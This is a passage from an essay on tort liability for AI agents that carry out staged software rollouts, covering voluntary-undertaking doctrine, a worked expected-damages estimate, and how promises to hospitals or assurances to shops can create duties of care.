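The company's lawyers might object that if the agent starts protecting people to whom the company owes no duty, it could give those people a claim they wouldn't otherwise have. American tort law generally doesn't require a passer-by to help an unconscious stranger, but someone who begins to help and does it carelessly can be liable. Lawyers call this a voluntary undertaking.

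This risk is limited. In the *Restatement*, the doctrine covers physical harm and applies mainly when careless help increases the danger or leads someone to rely on it. A staged rollout that the company never advertises will rarely do either. Even if the rollout misses a fault, strangers are usually no worse off than they would have been without it.

The lawyers could estimate the risk in dollars. Suppose the company's updates still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage after the rollout, and a court would then have a one-in-20 chance of treating the rollout as an undertaking and awarding strangers their whole $1 billion loss. The expected damages are $50,000, which raises the company's cost for the rollout from $200,000 to $250,000. The agent should report that increase. But the damages only move money from the company to the strangers, so apart from legal fees they don't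 add to the rollout's cost for people as a whole. On the net-loss figures, the rollout would be worthwhile even if the whole $250,000 counted.

Promises create a greater risk than precautions. Suppose the company tells hospitals that it always tries updates on a few machines first, and one hospital stops keeping paper copies of patients' drug charts. If the agent later skips that trial to save a day, patients may be in more danger than if the company had never promised anything. They would be in that danger even if no court could hear a claim, so the agent should either keep the promise or warn the hospital in time for it to bring back the paper charts.

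An assurance can also create liability for lost money. The bean weighers in *Glanzer* owed the buyer care because they sent the buyer a certificate, knowing the buyer would rely on it. If an agent assures a particular shop that an update is safe to install on a busy Saturday, its company may owe the shop a similar duty. Without the assurance, the shop could not have sued over the outage. The company could avoid most of this risk by testing carefully and telling nobody the results, but its customers would then know less about the software when deciding how many backups to keep.
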